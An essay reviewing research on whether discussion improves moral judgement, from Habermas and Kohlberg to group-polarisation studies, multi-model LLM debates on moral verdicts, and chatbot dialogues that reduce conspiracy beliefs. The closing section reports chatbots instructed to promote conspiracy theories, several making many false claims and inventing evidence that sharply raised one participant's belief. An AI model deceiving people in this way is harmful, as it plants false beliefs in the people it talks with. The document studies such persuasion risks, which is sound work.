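A person can carry out Rawls's method alone, but Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, argues that solitary reflection is not enough when people's lives and interests differ widely, and that they have to talk to one another. Immanuel Kant had asked people to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, and assumed that each person could imagine herself in everybody else's position. Habermas thinks people who live so differently can no longer rely on this.

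By his test, a norm is valid when everyone affected could accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if people generally followed it. They must accept it because the reasons convince them, so a bargain does not count. Condorcet's timetable would probably fail. Slaveowners might have agreed to it for compensation, and enslaved people under threat, but the reasons for it would not have convinced either group.

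The test is hard to apply because what everyone could accept may differ from what they accept at a real meeting. People may be too frightened to object, or one stubborn person may reject a fair norm. Habermas expects participants to be willing to revise how they see themselves and others, which helps with the stubborn person but makes it even harder to know what everyone could accept. Actual agreement is therefore only evidence that a norm is valid, and it is poor evidence when some participants have power over the rest.

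### When the people harmed object

Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power over others tend to confuse what they want with what is right. Arguments alone seldom correct them, because they can ignore them and carry on as before. The people they harm therefore have to make it difficult for them to do so, through what she calls contention. For example, enslaved people escaped, broke tools and published testimony, and abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar.

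Contention can also supply evidence. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson answers that a steady stream of slaves escaped north, while no such stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. The escapes were evidence against the slaveholders' false factual claim, and they came from the people best placed to know.

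People who had been harmed also corrected their allies. Many white abolitionists objected mainly to slavery's cruelty and thought they owed its victims pity and protection, whereas black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. According to Anderson, freed people gained more freedom by taking part in disputes over the terms of work after emancipation than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

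Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that the rejection of slavery was moral learning without assuming that our present view is right. She answers with a comparison to drug trials. Keeping doctors and patients from knowing who received the real drug removes a known source of error, so the result deserves more trust, even though it isn't guaranteed to be true. In the same way, a moral conclusion deserves more trust if people reached it after counteracting the biases of the powerful. This lets us call a change an improvement without already knowing the right answer, but it doesn't prove that the new view is correct.

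Tam doubts that the British campaign against the slave trade fits this account. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly, and most of the founders and petitioners were white Britons. She also argues that many Britons already understood that slavery was wrong, and that campaigners moved them by appealing to national honour. If so, the campaign changed what people did more than what they judged to be right, and was not a correction in the sense used here. John Newton, who had worked in the trade before he became a clergyman, is a single counterexample. The Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery* describes his 1788 confession that he had found the trade "disagreeable" but had felt no moral scruples about it at the time.

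Contention can't be the only way to correct moral errors, because animals, infants and future generations can't protest. Mass protest also doesn't show that the protesters are right, since large numbers of white southerners organised against desegregation. On Anderson's argument, their protest counts for less because they were defending power over other people. Who holds power over whom is at least a factual question, and observers can often answer it without first deciding who is right.

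### When an equally good judge disagrees

Objections from people with less power are one reason to doubt a moral judgement. Philosophers dispute whether disagreement from somebody equally capable is, by itself, another. David Christensen's example is a restaurant bill. Suppose two friends who split bills in their heads are each right 90% of the time, independently, and tonight they get different answers. Before they compare answers, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that only the first is right, the same chance that only the second is, and a 1% chance that both are wrong. Given that they disagree, each has a 47% to 50% chance of being right, and should be much less confident than before.

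Adam Elga argues more generally that if someone has good reason to think another person is as reliable as she is, she should give that person's opinion as much weight as her own. If she favoured her own answer whenever they disagreed, she could conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking who was right.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the original evidence. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds for her answer. Two people with foolish opinions would not become reasonable by meeting halfway. The usual reply is that the friend who made the mistake also thinks she added up correctly, so neither can follow the advice "stand firm if you reasoned well". Kelly seems right that the two answers may not be equally well supported, but until the friends check the bill again, neither can safely act on that difference.

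It is much harder to establish that two people are equally reliable on moral questions. The friends can check old receipts, but people often judge someone's moral sense by whether she agrees with them. Opponents on abortion usually disagree about many connected questions as well, so neither considers the other an equally good judge. Elga accepts that his rule therefore does not require them to give way. But a slaveholder could have dismissed every abolitionist on the same grounds. Christensen tries to prevent this by requiring people to assess an opponent without relying on the reasoning in dispute, though on moral questions that may leave them little basis for a judgement. A Public Discourse review of Kelly's book on bias describes a similar deadlock in politics, where two equally informed and rational opponents are each bound to think the other biased.

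We can have some grounds for trusting a person's judgement without first settling the moral question. We can ask who profits from a practice, who knows it at first hand and who has made factual mistakes about it. All three answers would have given Condorcet reason to become less confident if enslaved people had rejected his timetable. We should ask the same questions about people who agree with us, since people who share an interest or an upbringing may also share a bias.

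### Taking someone's word for it

A person who loses confidence in her own view might adopt someone else's. Alison Hills objected to this in 2009, using the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but says Eleanor does not understand why. She could not explain her judgement or work out what follows for leather or fish. Hills thinks we have strong reason to want this understanding, because acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an action right.

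One reply is that understanding can wait when other people would suffer in the meantime. A slaveowner who freed his slaves because a friend told him to would have done far better than one who kept them while he thought it over. Some deference also seems unavoidable, because people who have never been enslaved have to rely on others to learn what it is like. Hills's argument is compatible with taking advice and then thinking it through for oneself, which a good discussion should help people do. Right verdicts alone won't show whether they have done so, but new cases could test their moral understanding, much as new logic problems showed which of the Swiss students could solve them without their groups.

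### Which standards need moral facts?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. We can call Condorcet's forecast mistaken without assuming realism, because his error was about ordinary facts. Correcting an inconsistency doesn't require realism either, because someone who regards moral judgements as expressions of attitude can still want her attitudes to fit together. Rawls said that reflective equilibrium does not presuppose objective moral truths, though some realists treat reflective equilibrium as evidence of such truths.

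Realists can value a neglected viewpoint as a source of evidence that others missed. Habermas, who rejects realism about morality, gives such viewpoints a larger role. He thinks agreement can only indicate that a factual claim is true, but that it helps make a norm valid. He calls moral rightness analogous to truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* objects that he never explains the basis of the analogy. His view also seems to conflict with the requirement that ground truth be independent of the dialogue. He can avoid this conflict because the agreement that matters is one that everyone affected could reach under fair conditions. An actual group can therefore still be wrong, but nobody can look up what that agreement would be.

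Realism matters most when someone passes all four tests and still seems wrong. An example would be a slaveholder who has his facts right, applies his principles consistently, has listened to the people he enslaves and would keep his view after any amount of reflection. A realist can say that he is mistaken about a moral fact. Without realism, one can still condemn him, but it is harder to say what he has got wrong. Real slaveholders would seldom have passed all four tests, because they relied on false claims about their slaves' contentment.

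Experimenters can therefore measure some improvements without settling whether moral facts exist. They can check the factual beliefs behind a judgement and see whether people treat matched cases alike. They can record whether a discussion included the people affected, but not whether participants gave those people's objections the right weight. It takes longer to test whether views hold up under reflection, and the results can be ambiguous. When opinions drift back, as they did after America in One Room, participants may have rejected their new views after further thought, or they may have forgotten the arguments.

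## Does discussion improve moral judgement?

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought moral reasoning could be good or bad whatever verdict it supported. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. Kohlberg's interviewers cared more about people's reasons than about whether they thought Heinz should steal it. Someone who worries only that Heinz might go to prison reasons at a low stage. Someone who appeals to the law, or to what a good husband would do, reasons at a middle stage, and someone who weighs a right to life against a right to property reasons at a high one. Kohlberg held that people move up through these stages in a fixed order, and that each stage handles moral problems better than the one before. Researchers could therefore use the stages to score moral discussions without deciding what Heinz should do.

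### Dilemmas in the classroom

Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt led a Sunday-school class through such dilemmas. The pupils argued with one another, and Blatt drew attention to arguments roughly one stage above most pupils' own reasoning. Over about 12 weeks, most of the class moved up roughly a stage. Blatt and Kohlberg published this result in 1975, along with a larger trial in ordinary schools, where the gains were smaller. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues then tried the method with regular teachers in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (1977). Students advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others, and they were more likely to advance in classrooms that held more discussions.

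In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education. All of them used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that Rest had designed to replace Kohlberg's long interviews. Respondents choose which considerations matter most in a dilemma from a list, and score higher if they choose those typical of the highest stages. Programmes built on dilemma discussion had a modest effect, which was larger in adults than in younger people. Programmes lasting three to 12 weeks worked best.

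Georg Lind, who developed his own version of the method, gives a higher estimate. His *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited* puts the effect at a correlation of 0.40, equivalent to a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations between groups of equal size. The more cautious estimate is safer to rely on, because few educational programmes achieve an effect as large as Lind's and because the cautious figure covers a defined set of studies.

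### Working on a partner's reasons

In these programmes, a teacher or researcher steered the discussion. *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980) reports a study in which pairs of undergraduates argued alone. Each pair discussed five dilemmas, one per 45-minute meeting. Students were interviewed before and after, and their reasoning was scored on a scale where one stage is worth 100 points. Those whose partner was about a third of a stage above them gained about 30 points. Those whose partner was at the same stage, or up to a full stage above, gained 11 to 13, hardly more than the 7 points gained by students who had no discussions. A better reason may help only if the listener could almost have reached it herself, much as a group can adopt the solution to a logic problem only if its members can recognise it.

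Berkowitz and his colleague John Gibbs then searched the transcripts for what distinguished the pairs that had advanced. They settled on remarks they called transactive, in which a speaker works on the partner's reasoning instead of just stating a view. One student argued that it wasn't morally wrong for Heinz to steal if he felt it was best. The partner asked whether it would then be right to shoot everyone wearing a hat, if the gunman thought that was best. In a discussion of mercy killing, by contrast, one student said that breaking the law did not make the doctor's action wrong, and the other simply agreed.

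In a pair that had advanced, 32% of remarks were transactive, compared with 6% in a pair that had not. Berkowitz and Gibbs scored these transcripts without knowing which pair had advanced, and found the same pattern in further small tests and in their 1983 study. Merely paraphrasing a partner's view, which counsellor training seemed to encourage, did not appear to predict progress.

The evidence is only correlational. Students who were about to advance anyway may have been better at analysing arguments. The researchers had also developed their categories by reading discussions from the same project.

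Kruger (1992), in *The effect of peer and adult-child transactive discussions on moral reasoning*, found that children who discussed dilemmas with another child reasoned better afterwards than children who discussed them with an adult. The adults could presumably offer more advanced reasons, but the children worked on those reasons less actively, and active discussion was associated with better reasoning whoever the partner was. If children tend to defer to adults, they may accept a good answer but learn little from it.

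### What do the scores measure?

All these gains are improvements by Kohlberg's standard, which is open to the obvious objection that it rewards a style of reasoning. Berkowitz explains that interviewers score only a student's justification for her verdict. She can therefore reverse her verdict on Heinz without changing her score, or raise her score while keeping a wrong verdict.

Rest and colleagues defended the standard in *Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, arguing that "higher is better" ethically as well as psychologically. That is a philosophical claim that no questionnaire can establish. Higher stages do take more people's interests into account, so the scores have some connection to the standard of hearing neglected viewpoints. But a person can appeal to universal rights in an interview while ignoring the people whose rights are at stake.

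A 1983 experiment strengthens the objection. Nicholas Emler and colleagues had students complete the Defining Issues Test as themselves and then as they imagined a political radical would. Conservative students scored higher when posing as radicals. They evidently already understood the high-scoring considerations but had preferred others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their moral reasoning was less developed. A discussion programme could likewise raise scores by teaching students which reasons sound impressive.

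*To kill or not to kill*, a survey of moral decision-making measures, considers the test reliable enough to be a candidate for the field's gold standard. The survey adds that the test is less useful for comparing people who reason maturely but disagree, for example about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several.

A higher score for moral judgement is weak evidence that someone will behave better. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of programmes meant to improve young offenders' moral judgement. The programmes raised moral judgement by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to put the average participant ahead of about 65% of the comparison group, but their effect on reoffending was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the gains in judgement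 were meaningless, because young people may break the law for many reasons other than poor moral reasoning.

### Intuitions and other people's reasons

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach a moral verdict before they reason about it, whereas Kohlberg had assumed that they reach it by reasoning. On Haidt's social intuitionist model, a person who hears about an action immediately feels that it is right or wrong, then looks for reasons to support that feeling, as a lawyer would for a client.

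Haidt's most famous evidence comes from a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, by choice, using two kinds of contraception, and suffer no harm. Most people said at once that this was wrong. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out their reasons, such as the risk of birth defects, many admitted that they couldn't explain their judgement but kept it.

Other people matter a great deal in this model because individuals seldom question their own intuitions. Haidt describes two ways other people can change someone's mind. They can give reasons that make her see the case differently and so feel differently about it. For example, a description of a sow's life on a factory farm might do this for someone who has thought of pigs only as food. Her friends' judgement can also sway her without any reasons, through conformity, which does not inherently favour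 the better view. Haidt thinks people can also reach a new judgement alone, through reasoning or imagination, but rarely do so outside professions such as philosophy.

The theory resembles Mercier and Sperber's, in which people argue for their own side and need others to find the flaws in their arguments, but it is less optimistic about the result. A reason that persuades by arousing a feeling need not be a good one, and a misleading photograph might work as well as a sound argument.

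Two later studies suggest that reasons influence moral judgement more than Haidt allowed. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people who condemned the siblings did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would come of it, so they did have a reason. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave participants either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating the siblings' behaviour. The quality of the argument made no difference to people who answered immediately, but those who had to think for two minutes first were more tolerant after the strong argument than after the weak one. Whether this shift was a correction depends on whether the siblings did anything wrong. But people who respond to the quality of an argument can at least be corrected by good ones, if they have time to think during the conversation.

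### Confident moderates

Members of the team that ran the Buenos Aires estimation experiment later studied moral questions. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 4,274 people in live audiences in two countries to rate how acceptable they found the controversial action in each of several scenarios. Participants then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

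Successful groups often had members with extreme views who were not very sure of them, and one member who was very confident in a moderate view. These moderates, whom the researchers called "confident greys", had the most weight in the group's rating. The researchers think they acted as mediators.

This is useful for someone who needs a divided group to agree, but it shows only a shift towards agreement. A moderate rating is an improvement if the right answer lies near the middle of the scale. If an abolitionist, a slaveholder and a confident moderate had met in the 1780s, they might have settled on something like Condorcet's slow timetable for emancipation.

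### Groups and the greater good

Some moral discussions shift opinion in a consistent direction. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami gave groups of four or five people dilemmas in which somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. Participants judged each case privately, then together, then privately again. The groups' joint judgements were more utilitarian (more accepting of such acts) than the judgements their members gave privately before or afterwards.

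In a second, online experiment, participants' anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower after it. The researchers suggest that people find it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule when they are in a group. It is unclear whether lower anxiety improves moral judgement, because anxiety might distort a person's judgement or might be how they register the victim's point of view.

A utilitarian will think the shift improved members' judgement, while someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person for others' benefit will think it made their judgement worse. Members did not fully stand by the group's answers when they later answered in private. This counts somewhat against the group's answers, because one test of a moral judgement is whether it survives further reflection. But members had only a short time to reflect, and their private answers would have looked the same if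 they had simply returned to old habits of judgement.

Psychologists have tried to find out what changes in such groups. Someone who approves of sacrificing one person might care a lot about the people saved, care little about the rule against killing, or just be quick to act. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the dilemmas. Someone who gives more weight to consequences will approve more of harm that does great good and less of harm that does little, while someone who gives less weight to the rule will approve more of both. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marta Rokosz and colleagues used this method and found that human groups differed from individuals only in giving more weight to consequences. Paying closer attention to what an action does to people is easier to defend than caring less about moral rules,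 although both can lead to the same verdict on a given case.

### Did students eat less meat?

Few studies measure how moral discussion affects everyday behaviour. In one that does, published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

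Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied the ethics of meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained food receipts from campus restaurants for 495 students. Before the class, 52% of larger purchases in each group included meat. The figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

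Receipts are better evidence than questionnaires, which students may answer to please a teacher. But both groups held discussions, so comparing them shows the effect of the topic and cannot separate the effect of talking from that of reading or watching. In a follow-up published in 2021, the same researchers had every student read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, but showed only half the students a film about factory farms. Opinions shifted equally with and without the film, so the argument and discussion together were enough to change them, though one of the two might have been enough alone.

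Whether buying less meat is an improvement depends on whether the argument for vegetarianism is sound. The students had read a case for one side, so we would expect many to move towards it even if the case were bad. Some may have corrected false beliefs about how farms treat animals, but we cannot tell from the receipts whether they did.

Unlike the young offenders, the students changed their behaviour. A likely reason is that the class gave them an argument about one specific thing they did every day, and they could act on it at lunch.

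### AI models and the greater good

Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether AI models also become more utilitarian in groups. For each of six language models, they had two or three copies discuss each dilemma for six rounds to try to reach consensus. At every turn, a copy rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7. After the discussion, each copy gave a final rating in private. For comparison, copies also rated the same dilemmas alone.

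All six models became more accepting of harming one person to help others when they were in groups. The effect came from personal dilemmas, in which someone does the harm directly, for example by pushing a person to his death. The odds of a higher acceptability rating for these dilemmas were about 1.8 times as great in groups as for a single copy of a model. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person and save many, did not change significantly.

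Group polarisation doesn't explain this result. Working alone, the models gave average ratings between about 2.7 and 3.6 in personal dilemmas, on the disapproving side of the scale's midpoint, so polarisation would have made them disapprove more.

Ratings rose sharply in one discussion that the researchers published in full. Two copies of a model considered a case in which an enemy doctor forces a parent to choose which of two children will die in an experiment. If the parent refuses, both will die. The rating started at 2 and reached 6 by the eighth turn, as each copy praised the other's analysis and suggested that a slightly higher score might be warranted. One copy then raised it to 7 in private. Most later turns repeated a few considerations that had come up early, such as the parent's lack of real freedom, and neither copy argued for a lower score. The parent's choice could conceivably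 deserve a 6, but the transcript gives little sign that the copies reached that rating by testing each other's reasons.

The shift also depended on the kind of dilemma. A separate set of dilemmas distinguished harmful actions from harmful omissions, such as keeping quiet about a partner's infidelity to preserve a friend's relationship. The table shows the odds of a higher rating in groups relative to the odds for a single copy. Figures below 1 mean groups were less accepting, and a dash means no significant difference.

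| Model | Main dilemmas | Harmful actions | Harmful omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 | – | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 (groups of three only) | – | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 (borderline) |
| QwQ | 2.0 | 4.9 | – |

After discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became much less willing to excuse harmful omissions, and Qwen2.5 became less willing to excuse harmful actions. (The paper gives identical figures for Qwen3 and QwQ on actions, which may be a copying error.) The claim that discussion makes AI models more utilitarian is therefore too simple.

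The models also seemed to shift for different reasons. On a questionnaire about general principles, five of the six became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. Groups of GPT-4.1 were more willing to break a rule when doing so brought the best results. Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, a change that a utilitarian would consider worse. The paper is inconsistent about whether groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Its text reports an increase, but its results for individual models mostly show a decrease.

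The experiment shows a shift in ratings but does not show that interaction caused it. A single copy rated each dilemma once, whereas a group went through six rounds. The experiment had no baseline in which one copy reconsidered its own answer six times without dialogue, so some of the effect may come from writing at length about a dilemma and being invited to adjust the score.

### Who answers first

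AI models already advise people on everyday disputes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which the forum's users disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame, choosing among five verdicts, such as that the poster was at fault or that nobody was. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

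In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdict and explanation. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict on only 3.1% of the dilemmas when debating Claude and on 0.6%, or six cases, when debating Gemini. Claude revised 28.2% of its verdicts when debating GPT-4.1, and Gemini revised 41.2%. These percentages include the many cases where the models agreed from the start. When they initially disagreed with GPT-4.1, Claude revised its verdict more than 80% of the time and Gemini almost 90%.

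In the other format, the models answered in turn, and GPT-4.1 behaved quite differently. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed so readily that nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict receives a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

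score = starting preference + α × (1 if it was the model's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times it appeared in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times it has already appeared in this round)

The starting preference depends on the AI model and the dilemma. The researchers call α inertia, because it measures how strongly a model sticks to its last verdict, and they call the two γ terms conformity. The table converts α and the γ terms into odds ratios, so an entry of 1 means no influence and an entry of 2 means the odds of giving the verdict double.

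| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

A model that has not yet given a verdict might be equally likely to blame the writer or nobody. If another model has just blamed the writer, GPT-4.1's chance of doing the same rises from 50% to about 90% and Gemini's to 84%, while Claude's hardly changes.

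The names of these measures imply slightly more than the measures show. A model would score high on inertia if it had good reasons to keep its verdict, and high on conformity if it followed others because their explanations convinced it, although being persuaded is not conformity in the sense used here. The models always saw an explanation along with the verdict, so the statistics cannot show whether reasons led a model to keep or change its verdict.

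Still, the quality of the arguments does not easily explain the contrast between the formats, because GPT-4.1 read Claude's explanations in both. It usually accepted them if it had not yet answered and almost always rejected them if it had. Answering first can help human groups, but it seems to have kept GPT-4.1 from reconsidering.

The effect of speaking order is evidence of error, even though nobody knows the right verdicts. If a dilemma has one right verdict and the models reach different verdicts when they speak in a different order, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. When all three models took part, the group cleared the writer of blame in more than 70% of cases if GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Each experiment ran only once, so chance may explain some differences on individual dilemmas, but it is very unlikely to explain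 a pattern across 1,000 of them.

When models came to agree, their explanations also had more values in common, such as personal autonomy or empathy. This overlap could reflect a shared understanding, but it could also arise because a model that has just switched verdicts has to justify its new one, and most likely draws on the explanation it has just read. Haidt's account, in which people judge first and find reasons later, would predict the same overlap.

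Other tests suggest that revising a verdict and reaching agreement are fairly separate. Models told to value consensus as highly as correctness revised their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, revised 45% of its verdicts but still failed to reach agreement in about 30% of its debates. Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently. All of the study's results show how verdicts changed, not whether they improved, and the order effects count against the verdicts' reliability.

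### An AI in the student group

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) compared moral discussions in groups with and without an AI. In the study, 217 students discussed for ten minutes whether a self-driving car should be programmed to sacrifice its passenger, hit ten pedestrians, or choose between the two at random. Some groups had three students, while others had two students and an AI based on GPT-5 that posed as a third. The AI was either supportive, encouraging the others and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning what they said.

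The researchers counted how many of the students' claims came with a reason or acknowledged a limit. The share was 86% in groups with the supportive AI, 77% with the contrarian AI and 76% without an AI, and only the supportive AI made a significant difference. Students in those groups argued better by the standard of giving reasons, but this share, like a Kohlberg score, does not measure whether their conclusions were right. They may also have copied the style of their AI teammate, which always wrote in well-formed arguments.

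The contrarian's poor results are surprising given evidence that sincere dissent makes groups think harder. Most students did not realise that a teammate was an AI, so they had no obvious reason to dismiss it as playing a part. Perhaps ten minutes was too short, or the students answered its questions without defending their views more carefully.

After the discussion, 20.5% of the students changed their decision about the car. The estimated rate was 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive one and 17% without an AI, but these estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Students who had supported more of their claims with reasons were no more likely to change their minds. Their initial choice did predict a change. Those who had wanted the car to choose at random were the most likely to switch, and those who had wanted to save the ten pedestrians were the least likely.

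## Can conversation with an AI correct a person's false beliefs?

Conspiracy theories usually make factual claims, such as that the moon landings were faked, so it is easier to tell which changes of mind are corrections than it is with moral questions. Many psychologists have thought that believers resist evidence because the theories meet needs, such as a desire for control, that facts cannot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that believers had not heard good enough counterarguments. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a general rebuttal may never mention the evidence that convinced them. A language model can respond to the evidence each person brings up.

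### Eight minutes with a chatbot

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, explain why, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who believed a theory then exchanged messages with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. The model tried to talk some of them out of the theory, using the reasons they had given. With the control group, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether dogs make better pets than cats.

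In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both experiments reduced belief by about a fifth. After the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted the participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. (Most of the opinion changes at America in One Room had faded by ten months, so a longer follow-up would be useful.)

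These figures come from the original paper, before its data were corrected. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, include 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

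The study provides almost no evidence on whether talking to a chatbot can weaken true beliefs. Only 1.2% of participants, or about 25 people, named a theory that is unambiguously true, and the estimated effect on them could be anything from a 39-point fall in belief to a 52-point rise. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the chatbot's conversations as true. An accurate chatbot was therefore talking almost entirely to people who were wrong, which is the ideal situation for correcting errors.

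### Which part of the conversation matters?

*Just the facts* reports a follow-up experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew that it aimed to change their minds, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its messages short. It failed only when the researchers told it to persuade people without using counterevidence.

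That makes it unlikely that people changed their minds merely because a chatbot disagreed with them. They might still have changed their minds because they spent longer thinking about the theory. In a study republished by Brewminate, people's conspiracy beliefs softened after they reflected on them, with or without a chatbot. Comparison with the control group that talked about pets cannot rule out this explanation, because its members did not spend the same time reconsidering their theory.

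If an AI corrects false beliefs mainly by supplying facts, people may not need to get those facts through conversation. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written rebuttals of election rumours shortly before the 2024 presidential election, then showed them articles that spread the rumours. Some voters read the rebuttal as an article and others received the same content from a chatbot. The two formats reduced belief in the rumours about equally. Only a tenth of participants read the article, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also knew in advance which rumours to rebut. A conversation should have a greater advantage when each believer relies on different evidence.

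### Republicans and the 2020 election

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried the method on a belief closely linked to party loyalty. Before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot answered each person's specific claims, and another also adapted its arguments to the person's values. For comparison, a third chatbot insisted that the claims were false without giving reasons, and a fourth debated the merits of cats and dogs.

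Answering people's claims had small effects. According to the supplement by Hopkins and colleagues, it lowered their belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.6 points out of 100, and their confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points, compared with the conversation about pets. Adapting the arguments to people's values had no detectable further benefit. Insisting without giving reasons did not change people's confidence in their own claims, much as in the experiment without counterevidence.

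Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found a reduction of 10.6 points for theories about the same election. Their participants had chosen which theory to discuss, and the next election was further away, but neither difference clearly explains such a large gap. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland thesis, found that most people's views hardly changed. But *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a substantial reduction among 1,224 believers, so people do not always hold on to beliefs tied to their identity.

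According to the election study's abstract, the strongest believers changed most. The conversation may not have caused this difference, since people who score near the top of a scale tend to score lower the second time anyway. In most of the supplement's models, the conversation's effect did not depend on how strongly people had believed at the start.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

A chatbot that can correct people's false beliefs might also persuade them of new ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check classified about 91% of these theories as false and 2% as true. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and it was allowed to lie in all but one of the experiments.

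The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many of the chatbot's claims were false when it was promoting a theory:

| Model | Told to promote | Told to debunk | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
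| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When the AI was not instructed to argue accurately, the truth had no consistent advantage. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

In the logic experiments by Trouche and colleagues, by contrast, nobody gave up a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. People can check a step in a logic problem by thinking about it, but they can't check a claim about a government document or a chemical test that way, so such evidence can mislead even a demanding listener.

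Instructing GPT-4o to argue accurately cut the promoting effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory accurately, GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as it was without the instruction.

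Suppose, for simplicity, that all the theories were false. Conversations with standard GPT-4o would then make beliefs more accurate on average only if the model argued against the theory at least 48% of the time (11.9 ÷ 24.8). With the accuracy instruction, it would need to do so only 29% of the time.

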